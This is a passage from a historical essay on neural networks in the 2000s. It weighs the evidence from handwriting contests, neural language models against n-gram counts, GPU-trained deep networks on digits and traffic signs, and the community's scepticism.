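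Both systems received the same hand-designed measurements, 25 for each pen position or nine for each column of a scan, so the gap reflects only the sequence models. The comparison is therefore a good test of LSTM with CTC against HMMs, but a poor test of learned features. If anything, the dictionary size favoured the HMM, since earlier work had found that it performed best with 20,000 words. With 30,000 words the HMM did worse, while the network was still improving.

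The team also trained each network from four random starts, and the standard errors of the average scores were 0.3 and 0.8 points. The variation caused by starting weights, which Vapnik had complained about, was much smaller here than the lead of roughly ten points or more.

A contest has an advantage over this kind of experiment because supporters of the rival method run it themselves. In the journal comparison, one team ran both methods. Half of its members came from the Bern laboratory that had collected the handwriting, so the team knew the data well. Microsoft's recogniser for tablet computers gave a rough outside check. It scored 71.3% on the whiteboard lines, between the HMM and the network, although it had learned from other data and used a more sophisticated language model.

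### What a small field does to a win

Luck is a poor explanation of the 2009 results, even without considering the margins of victory. The contests in Arabic words, French words and single characters had seven, eight and four groups. If the groups in each contest had been equally good, a group that entered all three would have had a one in 224 chance of winning them all.

The more serious problem is that a contest ranks only the systems entered in it. In the contest on recorded pen movements, Vision Objects, a company that sold handwriting software, got 99.0% of the words right, and the network got 95.7%. The only other group, REGIM, got 52.7% with its best system. Without Vision Objects, the network would have won by 43 points and appeared far better than every other method. REGIM competed against the network in three of the four contests, so the network's wins were not over entirely separate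 sets of competitors. Two years later, the pen-movement contest still drew only three groups, with five systems between them, according to *Online Arabic Handwriting Recognition Competition* (2011).

The objection that few groups entered is weaker for the French contest, which drew seven rival groups, including Siemens. Small contests were also normal. The first ImageNet contest was not much bigger, and nobody later dismissed AlexNet because few groups had entered. It mattered more whether the best existing methods were entered. Earlier vision contests had given AlexNet a well-known score to beat, but people outside document analysis had no similar sense of whether 83.2% on French words was a strong score for an HMM.

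### The losers' replies

Some of the losing groups first improved their HMMs. In 2012, *Comparison of Bernoulli and Gaussian HMMs using a vertical repositioning technique*, by Doetsch, Hamdani and colleagues from teams in Aachen and Valencia, found that these models performed much worse when the ink sat too high or too low in the reading window. The teams corrected this by moving the window up or down until the ink was centred.

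In the Aachen group's slides *The RWTH Large Vocabulary Arabic Handwriting Recognition System*, Hamdani, Doetsch and colleagues (2013) compare word error rates on the Arabic town names.

| System | Word error |
|---|---|
| Plain HMM | 13.1% |
| LSTM with CTC, 2009 contest winner | 6.6% |
| HMM with repositioned windows | 6.4% |
| A different type of HMM, from Valencia | 6.2% |
| HMM with repositioned windows and LSTM features | 4.8% |

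So one hand-designed step had halved the HMM's error and closed its gap with the network. A sceptic could take that as evidence that networks were ahead only until someone thought harder about the problem, although the best system on the list included an LSTM network. The Aachen group trained the network to predict the HMM's states, then used its outputs as features for a new HMM. On a much larger collection of Arabic pages, adding LSTM features cut the word error from 25.9% to 19.9%.

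A2iA, a Paris company that had come second in the 2009 Arabic contest, used an HMM for the best system in a 2010 evaluation of Arabic handwriting recognition by NIST, the US standards institute. For the next evaluation it switched to two-dimensional LSTM networks with CTC, working directly from the image, as Bluche, Louradour and colleagues describe in *The A2iA Arabic Handwritten Text Recognition System at the OpenHaRT2013 Evaluation*. Its recognition rate rose from 62.3% to 81.6%. Part of the rise probably came from methods the new system borrowed from speech recognition for choosing its vocabulary and modelling which words follow which. The company also tried straightening the lines, correcting the slant and cleaning up noise before feeding the images to the network, but none of this helped.

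A2iA had not invented the method, so its experience comes closer to testing the complaint about tuning. Training directly on whole lines sometimes failed to make progress, and the engineers had to start with single words. Of eleven networks with different random starts, the company dropped two that did markedly worse, and the other nine scored between 73.9% and 75.0%. An engineer could therefore get a good result without being lucky, but had to know some tricks and train more than one network.

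Handwriting contests moved on to harder tasks in the same years. The 2011 French contest included whole blocks of lines as well as isolated words, according to the organisers' report, *ICDAR 2011* (Grosicki and El-Abed, 2011). The best systems had levelled off on isolated Arabic words, at an error that Bluche and colleagues put at 7% to 8%. A method that did not need lines cut into words or letters was more useful on the new tasks.

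### Whether the generalists noticed

General machine learning conferences did publish this work. ICML accepted the CTC paper in 2006, and NIPS accepted papers on handwriting from Graves and Schmidhuber's group in 2007 and 2008. The 2008 paper had "neural networks" in its title, a phrase that the NIPS organisers had linked to rejection in 2000. Two of the four editors of the 2008 proceedings were Bengio and Bottou, who already favoured neural networks.

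Acceptance is weak evidence of attention, though, and little else suggests that generalists changed their minds. The groups that took up LSTM in the following years, such as Aachen and A2iA, already worked on reading documents. Neural networks had never lost their standing in that field, so a generalist could regard the 2009 wins as another success in document reading, like the check reader and the digit records.

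That was a mistake, at least for the French result. To read a joined-up word from pixels, the network had to learn the features and positions of the letters together, whereas the check reader had relied on a hand-written segmenter to find the letters. The network nearly halved the best rival's errors, and its developers had reused most of their settings across languages. This result was noticeably more likely if networks were a good general method for sequences than if they were only good at small, regular patterns. It also suggested that networks could do well at speech recognition, which someone could have tested in 2009. Speech recognisers relied on the same HMMs, with the same assumption about context, and CTC had already beaten them on a small test of recognising speech sounds in 2006.

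## Neural language models before word embeddings

Speech recognisers also depend on a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next. Many phrases sound alike, and the language model helps the recogniser pick the one that people are more likely to say. Translation programs use one to tell fluent sentences from clumsy ones. In the early 2000s nearly all of these models relied on counts of short word sequences. Several groups then showed that neural networks predicted words better, but a network could take weeks to train and was slow to run, while counting took little computation and improved with every extra billion words. Researchers therefore disagreed about whether a real but modest gain justified the extra computing time.

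### Counting sequences of words

An n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it. A trigram model ($n = 3$) uses the last two. If "in the" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "bedroom" follows it 5 times, the model estimates the probability of "bedroom" after "in the" as 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

Most possible sequences never turn up. A vocabulary of 17,964 words, the size in one of the main experiments, allows 5.8 trillion different trigrams, and a text of 14 million words can contain at most about one in 400,000 of them. A bare count would give every new sequence a probability of zero, so n-gram models also use shorter ones. Suppose "in the pantry" never occurs, but "the" occurs 50,000 times, "the pantry" 10 times, and "pantry" 20 times in a million words. A model that puts a weight of 0.6 on the trigram, 0.3 on the pair and 0.1 on the single word estimates the probability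 of "pantry" as

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times \frac{10}{50{,}000} + 0.1 \times \frac{20}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000062$$

Kneser-Ney smoothing, the best method of the period, takes a little probability away from every sequence in the table and gives it to unseen ones, favouring words that occur after many different words.

Researchers compare language models by their perplexity on new text. If a model gave the $T$ words of the text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, then

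$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 10 × 50 × 1,000, or about 32. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a single probability of zero makes it infinite.

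### A list of numbers for every word

An n-gram model treats each word as unrelated to all the others. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom". It ought to make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, but counts for "cat" reveal nothing about "dog". Their network represents every word by a learned list of numbers, which researchers now call an embedding. In the largest experiment it predicted a word from the five before it as follows:

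1. Look up 100 numbers for each of the five words in a table that has a row for every word in the vocabulary. Join them into one list of 500.
2. Pass the 500 numbers to a hidden layer of 60 units with S-shaped curves.
3. Compute a score $y_i$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary, as a weighted sum of the 60 hidden outputs and the 500 numbers.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

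$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The lists start out random, and backpropagation adjusts them along with the weights. Words that appear in similar surroundings, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar lists. The network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many sentences about dogs.

Step 3, the output layer, made the model slower than an n-gram model, which just looks up its probabilities. The output layer takes 17,964 × 561, or about 10 million, multiplications for each word of text, while the hidden layer takes about 30,000, so 99.7% of the work is in the output layer. The network cannot skip any of it, because the sum in step 4 runs over the whole vocabulary even when training needs the probability of only one word.

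Bengio and colleagues trained networks on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English texts, and on 14 million words of Associated Press news. Five passes through the news took three weeks on 40 processors. On the Brown corpus, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312. The best network reached 276 alone and 252 when they averaged its probabilities with those of a trigram model. On the news, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 117, and the network, again averaged with a trigram model, reached 109.

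The network's advantage therefore shrank from 19% to 7% as the text grew. Counting may have been catching up, as it should when more text fills more of the table. But the network had probably not finished learning from the news. Training ended after three weeks, before its score on held-out text had started to get worse, which is the usual signal to stop. Two experiments were not enough to separate these explanations.

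### Cutting the cost

Holger Schwenk and Jean-Luc Gauvain, at the LIMSI laboratory in France, made neural language models fast enough for working speech recognisers. In *Using continuous space language models for conversational speech recognition* (2003), they cut the word error rate on telephone conversations by more than 0.4 percentage points compared with a carefully tuned n-gram model. Neural models suit conversation because little written text resembles it, which leaves n-gram counts sparse.

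French broadcast news was a harder test, since the rival n-gram model could learn from about 600 million words. Schwenk and Gauvain (2005), in *Training Neural Network Language Models On Very Large Corpora*, estimated that one pass through the newspaper texts alone would take more than 12 days. They saved time in three ways:

- The recogniser first used an n-gram model to produce a set of candidate transcripts, and the network only rescored these.
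- The network predicted only the 8,192 most common words, which covered about 85% of requests. The n-gram model handled the rest.
- Each pass used all 4 million words of broadcast transcripts but only a fresh random sample of the other texts.

The word error rate fell from 14.24% to 13.61%, eliminating about one error in 23, and the network added processing time equal to less than 5% of the recording's length. A network trained only on the 4 million words of transcripts had achieved a third of that improvement, which suggests that the network gained a lot from a small amount of highly relevant text.

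The gain was larger in translation. Schwenk and Koehn (2008), in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, had an ordinary system produce 1,000 candidate English versions of each Arabic sentence, then used a network to help re-rank them. BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, rose from 43.9 to 46.0. Some of the gain may have come from longer context, because the network used four or more previous words and the n-gram model used three. Schwenk and Koehn did not try re-ranking with a longer n-gram model.

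In 2008, Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton changed the output layer to avoid scoring every word. Their model places the vocabulary at the ends of a branching tree and reaches a word through a series of left-or-right decisions. If a word is reached by going left, then right, and the model gives 0.7 to left at the first fork and 0.2 to right at the second, the word's probability is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probabilities of the two options at each fork add up to one, so the probabilities of all the words do too, without any sum over the vocabulary. Reaching one of 17,964 words takes about 14 decisions.

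An earlier model by Frederic Morin and Yoshua Bengio used a tree based on a hand-built dictionary, and was fast but inaccurate. In *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, Mnih and Hinton built the tree from data. They trained a model on a random tree, then used its embeddings to repeatedly split the vocabulary into two groups of similar words. On Associated Press news, their best model combined four such trees and took 32 minutes for each pass through the text, against 6,420 minutes for a similar model that scored every word. Its perplexity was 112.1, against 117.0 for the model that scored every word and 123.2 for the best n-gram model. Unlike the 2003 network on the same news, it beat the n-gram models without being combined with a trigram model.

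*A NIPS paper*, a post on a machine learning blog, recommended the work mainly because the same technique could speed up any program that must assign probabilities to a large number of possible events. The praise was more for this technique than for neural language models.

Only perplexities in the same row of the table are comparable, because the n-gram scores of 117 and 123.2 on the same news text come from different set-ups.

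| Study | Test | Text available to the n-gram model | Best n-gram | Best with a network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Brown corpus | 0.8 million words | 312 | 252 | 19% |
| Bengio and colleagues | Associated Press | 14 million | 117 | 109 | 7% |
| Schwenk and Gauvain | French broadcasts | 600 million | 70.2 | 65.9 | 6% |
| Mnih and Hinton | Associated Press | 14 million | 123.2 | 112.1 | 9% |
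| Schwenk and Koehn | Arabic to English | 834 million | 74.9 | 60.5 | 19% |

The last row is evidence against the idea that count-based models would catch up with neural ones given enough text, but it isn't proof, because the tasks and context lengths differed.

### Two trillion words of counts

Google was meanwhile counting word sequences in much larger collections of text. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) announced a public release of counts from a trillion words and wrote that they had found "there's no data like more data". *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models trained on up to two trillion words, with up to 300 billion sequences stored across many machines.

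At that size even the smoothing had to be simple, and Brants and colleagues called their method Stupid Backoff. If the table contains a sequence, the model uses its plain proportion. If not, it drops the earliest word and multiplies the shorter sequence's score by a fixed factor, 0.4 in their system. For "in the pantry" in the earlier example, that gives 0.4 × 10/50,000 = 0.00008. The scores do not add up to one, so *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) had to rescale them before computing a perplexity. With enough text, the method performed nearly as well as Kneser-Ney smoothing.

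No network of the time could have been trained on two trillion words. At the speed of the 2003 experiment, a single pass through them would have taken 40 processors about 1,600 years. In 2010 Schwenk, in *Continuous-Space Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, still called it impossible to train a network directly on even three billion words, and used samples instead. Counting word sequences was therefore the right choice for a company with data centres and a translation service to run.

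For everyone else, the choice between more text and a neural network was less obvious. Schwenk and Koehn also tested the effect of more text. Nearly quadrupling it, from 834 million words to 3.1 billion, raised the BLEU score of a trigram model by 0.3 points. The network added 2.1 points to a 4-gram model and used about 1 GB of memory. The comparison is slightly unfair to n-gram models, because a 4-gram model of all 3.1 billion words did not fit into their machines and might have gained more. But groups that did build n-gram models from 126 billion to 975 billion words, in 2013 and 2014, reported gains of 0.5 to 1.4 points, in the same range as the networks' gains.

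Whether neural models outperformed n-grams could depend on the memory available. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) found that a neural model beat n-grams by one BLEU point when memory was limited to 1 GB, but did clearly worse than them without the limit. By then, translation was moving to networks that handled the entire process, and language models of this kind were becoming less important.

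In 2007, count-based models were the better choice for big translation systems, and adding a neural network was worthwhile where relevant text was scarce or the last half-point of accuracy mattered. But the networks' record deserved more weight as evidence about the future than this comparison suggests. Laboratories in Montreal, Paris and Toronto all found gains, even though English and French sentences are very different from small, regular images, and one change to the output layer made training about 200 times faster. These results would have been unlikely if networks had been useful only for reading characters.

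Stronger evidence came in 2010, when Tomáš Mikolov, a doctoral student in Brno, replaced the fixed window of previous words with a recurrent network without LSTM cells. In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues mixed several such networks and achieved roughly half the perplexity of a leading n-gram model. On read newspaper text, their recogniser made 18% fewer word errors than one using an n-gram model trained on the same amount of text. On a harder test, where the n-gram model had much more text, the improvement was about 5%. A year later, Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues reported about 10% fewer errors than a large 4-gram model on English broadcast news, more than twice the relative gain that Schwenk and Gauvain had found on French.

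The other half of a speech recogniser matches sounds to words, and neural networks had a longer history there. From the late 1980s Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan built hybrids in which an MLP took in several successive slices of sound and estimated the probability of each HMM state. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's estimate by the state's overall frequency gives this up to a constant. The hybrids matched conventional recognisers with fewer parameters, but most groups kept the conventional ones, which were easier to train on many machines at once and to adapt to a speaker. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used a deep pretrained network in a hybrid and got 23.0% of speech sounds wrong on TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. The best earlier system got 24.4% wrong, so the gain was narrow, and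 the test had only 192 sentences. In 2011, a year before AlexNet's comparable gain in image recognition, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%, which was too large a gain to put down to luck or tuning.

### Embeddings leave the language model

Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, at NEC's laboratory in Princeton, were more interested in the embeddings than in the predictions. Language researchers in 2008 usually wrote separate features for each task and gave them to a classifier such as an SVM. In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) instead trained one convolutional design on several tasks, with a shared table of embeddings. The hardest task was semantic role labelling, or working out who did what to whom. In "Mary sold the car", Mary is the seller and the car is the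 thing sold.

They learned the embeddings from 631 million words of Wikipedia. The network saw a stretch of 11 words, $s$, and a copy, $s'$, in which a random word had replaced the middle one. Its job was to score the real stretch at least one point higher, with a penalty of

$$\max(0,\; 1 - f(s) + f(s'))$$

If the real stretch scores 2.3 and the copy 1.9, the penalty is 0.6. The network computes only two scores for each comparison, whereas the 2003 model computed one for every word in the vocabulary. The learned lists grouped words sensibly. The nearest neighbours of "reddish" included "yellowish" and "greenish", and those of "xbox" included "playstation".

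With embeddings of 50 numbers, the network mislabelled 17.3% of words at role labelling when it trained on that task alone. Adding the Wikipedia training reduced this to 14.3%, against 16.5% for a leading system that relied on a grammatical analysis of each sentence, which specialists thought essential. One weakness of the comparison is that Collobert and Weston scored single words, while specialists usually scored whole labelled phrases, where one wrong word can make the whole phrase count as wrong.

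In an interview published by Facebook (2018), where both later worked, Collobert and Weston admit that they had not understood the field's measures when they presented a forerunner of their 2008 system in 2007. Several language researchers argued with them after the talk, and the 2007 paper gathered 68 citations in ten years. They think the main objection was that their approach threatened features others had spent years developing. The 2008 paper did better at a machine learning conference, where the audience asked about the embeddings, but a longer version took two years to get into print. The approach was also unattractive to copy because it needed so much computing. According to the 2008 paper, the language model took a week to train, but Collobert recalls in NEC's *From the Frontline of the Research on Machine Learning in the US* that the first successful run had been going for two months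 and that they had almost forgotten it.

According to *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing*, other researchers widely adopted pretrained embeddings only years later. The turning point was word2vec, which Mikolov, by then at Google, released in 2013 with several colleagues, including Jeffrey Dean, who had also worked on the two-trillion-word n-gram models. Word2vec dropped the hidden layer, the part that gives a network its flexibility, and predicted a word directly from the embeddings of its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. It also replaced the full output layer with either a word tree or a comparison against a few random words. It could learn from 1.6 billion words in less than a day, and anyone could download the code or the trained embeddings and add them to an existing system. Without a hidden layer, word2vec was hardly a neural network, so its popularity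 is good evidence that learned features beat hand-designed ones for words, but much weaker evidence for deep networks.

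## Plain networks trained on graphics cards

Word2vec gained its speed by dropping the hidden layer. In 2010, Schmidhuber's group in Lugano had instead trained plain networks with up to nine hidden layers and gained speed by using a graphics card. The experiment was relevant to whether the method itself had held large networks back, as Vapnik thought, or whether slow computers and small data sets had, as Hinton thought. It was also relevant to whether deep networks needed pretraining.

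### Three times faster, then a hundred

A graphics card (GPU) has hundreds of small processors that do the same arithmetic on different numbers at once, which video games need for colouring pixels. Neural networks need much the same kind of computation. Five million weights connect a layer of 2,500 units to one of 2,000, and the multiplications by those weights can be done in parallel.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a small plain network on MNIST with graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars. They had also considered SVMs, HMMs and matching with stored examples, but ruled them out because these methods fetch too much data from memory. The better card for training ran 3.3 times as fast as ordinary code on a 3 GHz processor. A well-tuned mathematics library made the processor 2.2 times as fast, however, so the card was only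 about 1.5 times as fast as the tuned code. A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard found much the same for convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. A card gave a speed-up of 3.1 to 4.1, and better code on an ordinary processor gave 2.4 to 3.0.

The gap widened with every generation of cards, as Steinkraus and colleagues had expected. The cards also became much easier to program in 2007, when the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a language much like C. Before that, programmers had to express each calculation as a drawing operation. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a card to pretrain a network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. The earlier pretrained networks they listed for comparison had fewer than four million. In *Accelerating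 Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) trained convolutional networks 95 to 115 times as fast as on a single processor core.

### Five plain networks

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep MLPs really failed under plain backpropagation or just needed more training time. They used one Nvidia GTX 280 card and MNIST, and trained each network like this:

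1. Start from small random weights, with no pretraining.
2. Before every pass, distort all 60,000 training digits afresh, with the elastic wobbles that Simard and colleagues had introduced plus random stretching and either rotation or slanting. Tilt most digits by up to 15 degrees, but a 1 or a 7 by only half as much, because the two look alike.
3. Run backpropagation one image at a time, with steps that shrink from pass to pass.
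4. Keep the version that makes the fewest errors on the undistorted training digits, and score that version on the test digits.

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Hours on the card | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 million | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 million | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 million | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 million | 114.5 | 0.35% |
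| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 million | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the computer's own processor. The best network trained for 114.5 hours on the card, so it would have needed about 4,580 hours, or 190 days, without it. The true figure is slightly lower because the card sped up the distortions only tenfold. Special processor instructions could have cut the time by a factor of four at most, to nearly seven weeks. Cireşan and colleagues say that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried MLPs on MNIST in the 1990s, so the same run would have taken about ten years then.

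### Hardware or algorithms

They concluded that "this ongoing hardware progress may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected the future to belong to methods that combined both. The MNIST record is weak evidence for this conclusion. They called 0.35% "significantly better" than the earlier 0.39% and 0.40%, but the difference is four or five misclassified digits, and the standard error on a count of about 40 errors is about six. The 0.35% was also the best result from five networks.

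The improvement over small plain networks is much better established. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units. These networks had an error rate of about 1.8% when trained on the original digits and about 0.7% when trained on distorted ones. The large network had an error rate of 0.35%. Distortion therefore removed about 60% of a small network's errors, and greater size removed half of the rest. The greater size depended on the graphics card, but the distortion algorithm dated from 2003, and without it the large network, with its 12 million weights, would have overfitted badly.

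Simard and colleagues had also reached 0.40% in 2003, on the computers of the time, because their convolutional network had knowledge of images built into it. Plain networks lacked that knowledge and needed seven more years of hardware progress to match the result on digits. The Lugano group estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, which is a factor of 25 to 125 over seven years.

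The experiment weakened the belief that deep networks could not learn from random weights. A network with nine hidden layers trained without getting stuck and reached a much lower error than the small networks. On the graphics card, networks with up to 12 million weights fell below 1% error in less than two hours, which would have taken about three days on an ordinary processor. The card was needed to set the record, but anyone with a desktop computer and the distortion method could have discovered in a week that deep plain networks train.

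The group set its next record in March 2011 by averaging the outputs of seven of the large networks, six of them each trained on digits squeezed to a different width. Individually, the networks got between 0.35% and 0.52% of digits wrong, and together they got 0.31% wrong. This was again only four digits better than the previous record, but clearly better than the networks' average error of 0.43%.

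### From digits to photographs

Distortions gave the digit networks a practically endless supply of training images, but photographs had no such supply. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes convolutional networks on newer cards. On the NORB toys, the distortions that had helped with digits made results worse, since rotating or warping a flat picture does not imitate turning a solid object. Shifting the pictures slightly helped, and adding a fixed layer of hand-chosen contrast filters helped further. Together they cut the error from 7.9% to 2.5%, below the previous record of 2.9%.

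The graphics card also let the group measure how much its results depended on the random starting weights. The group trained the final NORB network from 100 different random starts, and the errors ranged from 1.7% to 3.7%. The results did depend on the starting weights, as Vapnik had complained. The 100 runs, of about five passes each, took one card roughly twelve days, and an ordinary processor would have needed about two years.

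CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories, came closer to what the sceptics had asked for, although each picture is only 32 pixels square. Shifting the training pictures cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3%. Tripling the number of filters made each pass almost five times as long but gained less than a point, and adding still more gained nothing. With 50,000 photographs to learn from, computation was no longer the main limit. The final error of 19.5% was barely better than the previous record of 20.4%, set by a method that learned its features without labels. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reached 11.2% by also stretching and rotating the pictures and averaging the outputs of eight networks (*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, 2012).

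That paper also covers a task with many labels, a Chinese collection of handwritten characters with 938,679 training images in 3,755 categories. It has nearly as many images as ImageNet and more categories. Training a network on this collection took days on a graphics card and would have taken more than a year without one. The network got 6.5% of the test characters wrong, against 10.0% for the best earlier method, which used hand-designed features. With 234,228 test characters, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The group also won the contest in reading scanned characters at ICDAR in 2011, as Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016) recount. Every entry in a similar contest the year before had used traditional methods. The best score in 2011 was 92.2% correct on images the entrants had never seen, according to Liu, Yin and colleagues (2011) in *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition*.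 This was good evidence that learned filters do better with many labels, but a sceptic could still argue that it applied only to reading documents.

### Traffic signs against people

Entrants in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark had to sort pictures of traffic signs into 43 types. Researchers in Bochum cut the pictures out of about ten hours of video from a car's camera, with blur, glare and bad light. More than 20 teams took part in an online round in January 2011. The Lugano group won with 98.98% by combining a convolutional network with a plain one that worked from HOG features, according to the benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. LeCun's group came second with a convolutional network that learned everything from pixels and classified just one fewer image correctly. The best kernel machine scored 97.88%.

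For the final that summer, the Lugano group dropped the HOG features and averaged the outputs of 25 convolutional networks. The organisers, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, report the scores in *Man vs. Computer* (2012), and the number of errors can be calculated from them.

| Entrant | Correct | Errors in 12,630 images (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 convolutional networks, Lugano | 99.46% | 68 |
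| Best person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average person | 98.84% | 147 |
| Convolutional network, LeCun's group | 98.31% | 213 |
| 500 voting decision trees on HOG features | 96.14% | 488 |
| Simple linear classifier on HOG features | 95.68% | 546 |

The average human score came from 32 people, who each classified about 400 images, shown beside an enlarged and a brightened copy. The organisers then gave eight people a trial set of 500 images, and the best of them classified the whole test set. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, Schmidhuber calls the networks the first superhuman system in a controlled visual contest, and twice as good as the human subjects. The average person did make about twice as many errors as the networks, but the best person made only about 1.5 times as many.

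Even the networks' lead over the best person is uncertain. Stallkamp and colleagues calculated about a 1.4% probability of such a gap arising by chance, but their test treats every image as independent. The camera took 30 pictures of each physical sign as the car approached, so the 12,630 images show only 421 signs. One overexposed sign caused more than 15% of the networks' errors, and a few signs like it could have changed the ranking.

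The committee made about a seventh as many errors as the best HOG entry in the final, a gap too large to put down to luck. Entrants had about 900 training pictures per type of sign, against 30 per category in Caltech-101, which again fits the idea that learned features beat hand-designed ones when labels are plentiful. The domain was narrow, as Schmidhuber grants, since people design signs to be easy to tell apart and even a simple linear classifier got 96% right. But the result favored the view that hand-designed features were near their limit over the view that networks only suited clean digits, and a vision researcher who knew HOG well had reason to take it seriously.

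### What an observer in 2010 could have worked out

The digit networks could not have scaled up to handle photographs. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 inputs. Connecting each to 2,500 units takes 491 million weights in the first layer alone, or about two gigabytes, twice the memory of the graphics card that the Lugano group used. Larger images required convolutional networks, and Scherer and Behnke had already published timings for those. One of their larger networks, for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, took 0.034 seconds per training picture on a graphics card and 3.75 seconds on a processor.

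At the published speeds, one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would take about 11 hours on a graphics card and 52 days on a processor. Halving the width and height of the pictures leaves a quarter of the pixels, which would cut a pass on the card to about three hours and fifty passes to about six days. Anyone could have calculated in 2010 that the experiment was feasible. In 2012, AlexNet, a much larger network, took five to six days to train on two newer cards.

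The calculation does not show how accurate the network would be, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Scherer and Behnke's network got 8.6% wrong on the plain NORB toys, worse than the networks that LeCun's group had trained without graphics cards. The 2010 digit experiment was strong evidence that deep networks could learn from random weights, but only weak evidence that they would soon win on photographs. An observer could reasonably have doubted that they would win on ImageNet and still have wanted somebody to try. In December 2009, Scherer and Behnke had called the use of convolutional networks on high-resolution photographs "largely unexplored" and named it as their next step.

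## Why the results did not change opinion

Few researchers outside the neural network groups took that next step before 2012. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have all explained why, but they did so after their approach had succeeded, and an author whose paper is rejected doesn't see how many others were rejected too. Documents from the time, counts of papers, and the memories of people who had not committed to neural networks are better evidence.

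In *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), an online notebook that he still updates, the Carnegie Mellon statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls gathering from the press in the early 1990s that Hinton and his students were going to take over the world. He then watched neural networks virtually disappear from the proceedings of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). He included them in a data-mining course in 2008, felt "very retro" for doing so, and dropped them the next year. The later revival struck him as a bit weird, especially because the public rhetoric had not changed. He admits that part of his reaction may be sour grapes, since deep learning took over around the time he got tenure.

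In lecture slides from November 2004, the lecturer asks of neural networks, "Why do they have such a bad rap?" before turning to SVMs (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004). Neural networks therefore already had a bad reputation, and their supporters did not invent it after the methods succeeded. The causes of that reputation are harder to establish.

### Reviewers, luck and money

According to Simard and colleagues, the NIPS organisers found in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was correlated with rejection, while SVMs, Bayesian networks (probability models drawn as diagrams) and variational methods (ways of approximating hard probability calculations) were correlated with acceptance. Bengio, quoted by Deep Dojo, remembers having to pressure his students to work on neural networks because they feared rejection. He says rejection happened "quite a bit", for reasons like "We don't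 do neural nets anymore."

Prejudice would mean that network papers did worse than equally good papers on other subjects. A correlation with titles can't show that, because it doesn't account for the papers' quality. By 2000 many able newcomers may have chosen SVMs, and anyone with a good network paper had a reason to keep "neural network" out of the title.

Bengio's memories are also hard to interpret because reviewing is very noisy. In 2014 Neil Lawrence and Corinna Cortes had two committees judge the same NIPS submissions separately. Lawrence's post *Salon des Refusés* (2016) quotes the conclusion that most papers would be rejected if the conference repeated its reviewing. Suppose a conference accepts 25% of ordinary submissions and prejudice halves that rate for neural network papers. A network paper is then rejected 87.5% of the time instead of 75%, so a single rejection is only 1.17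 times as likely with prejudice as without it. It would take fifteen rejections in a row to raise that ratio to ten.

Neural network researchers weren't the only ones who complained about rejections. In a survey by ICML (2012), one respondent said that really novel papers, or ones that define a new area, are "almost always rejected". But caution about novelty doesn't explain the remark Bengio remembers, since reviewers who say they no longer do neural nets think the subject is old.

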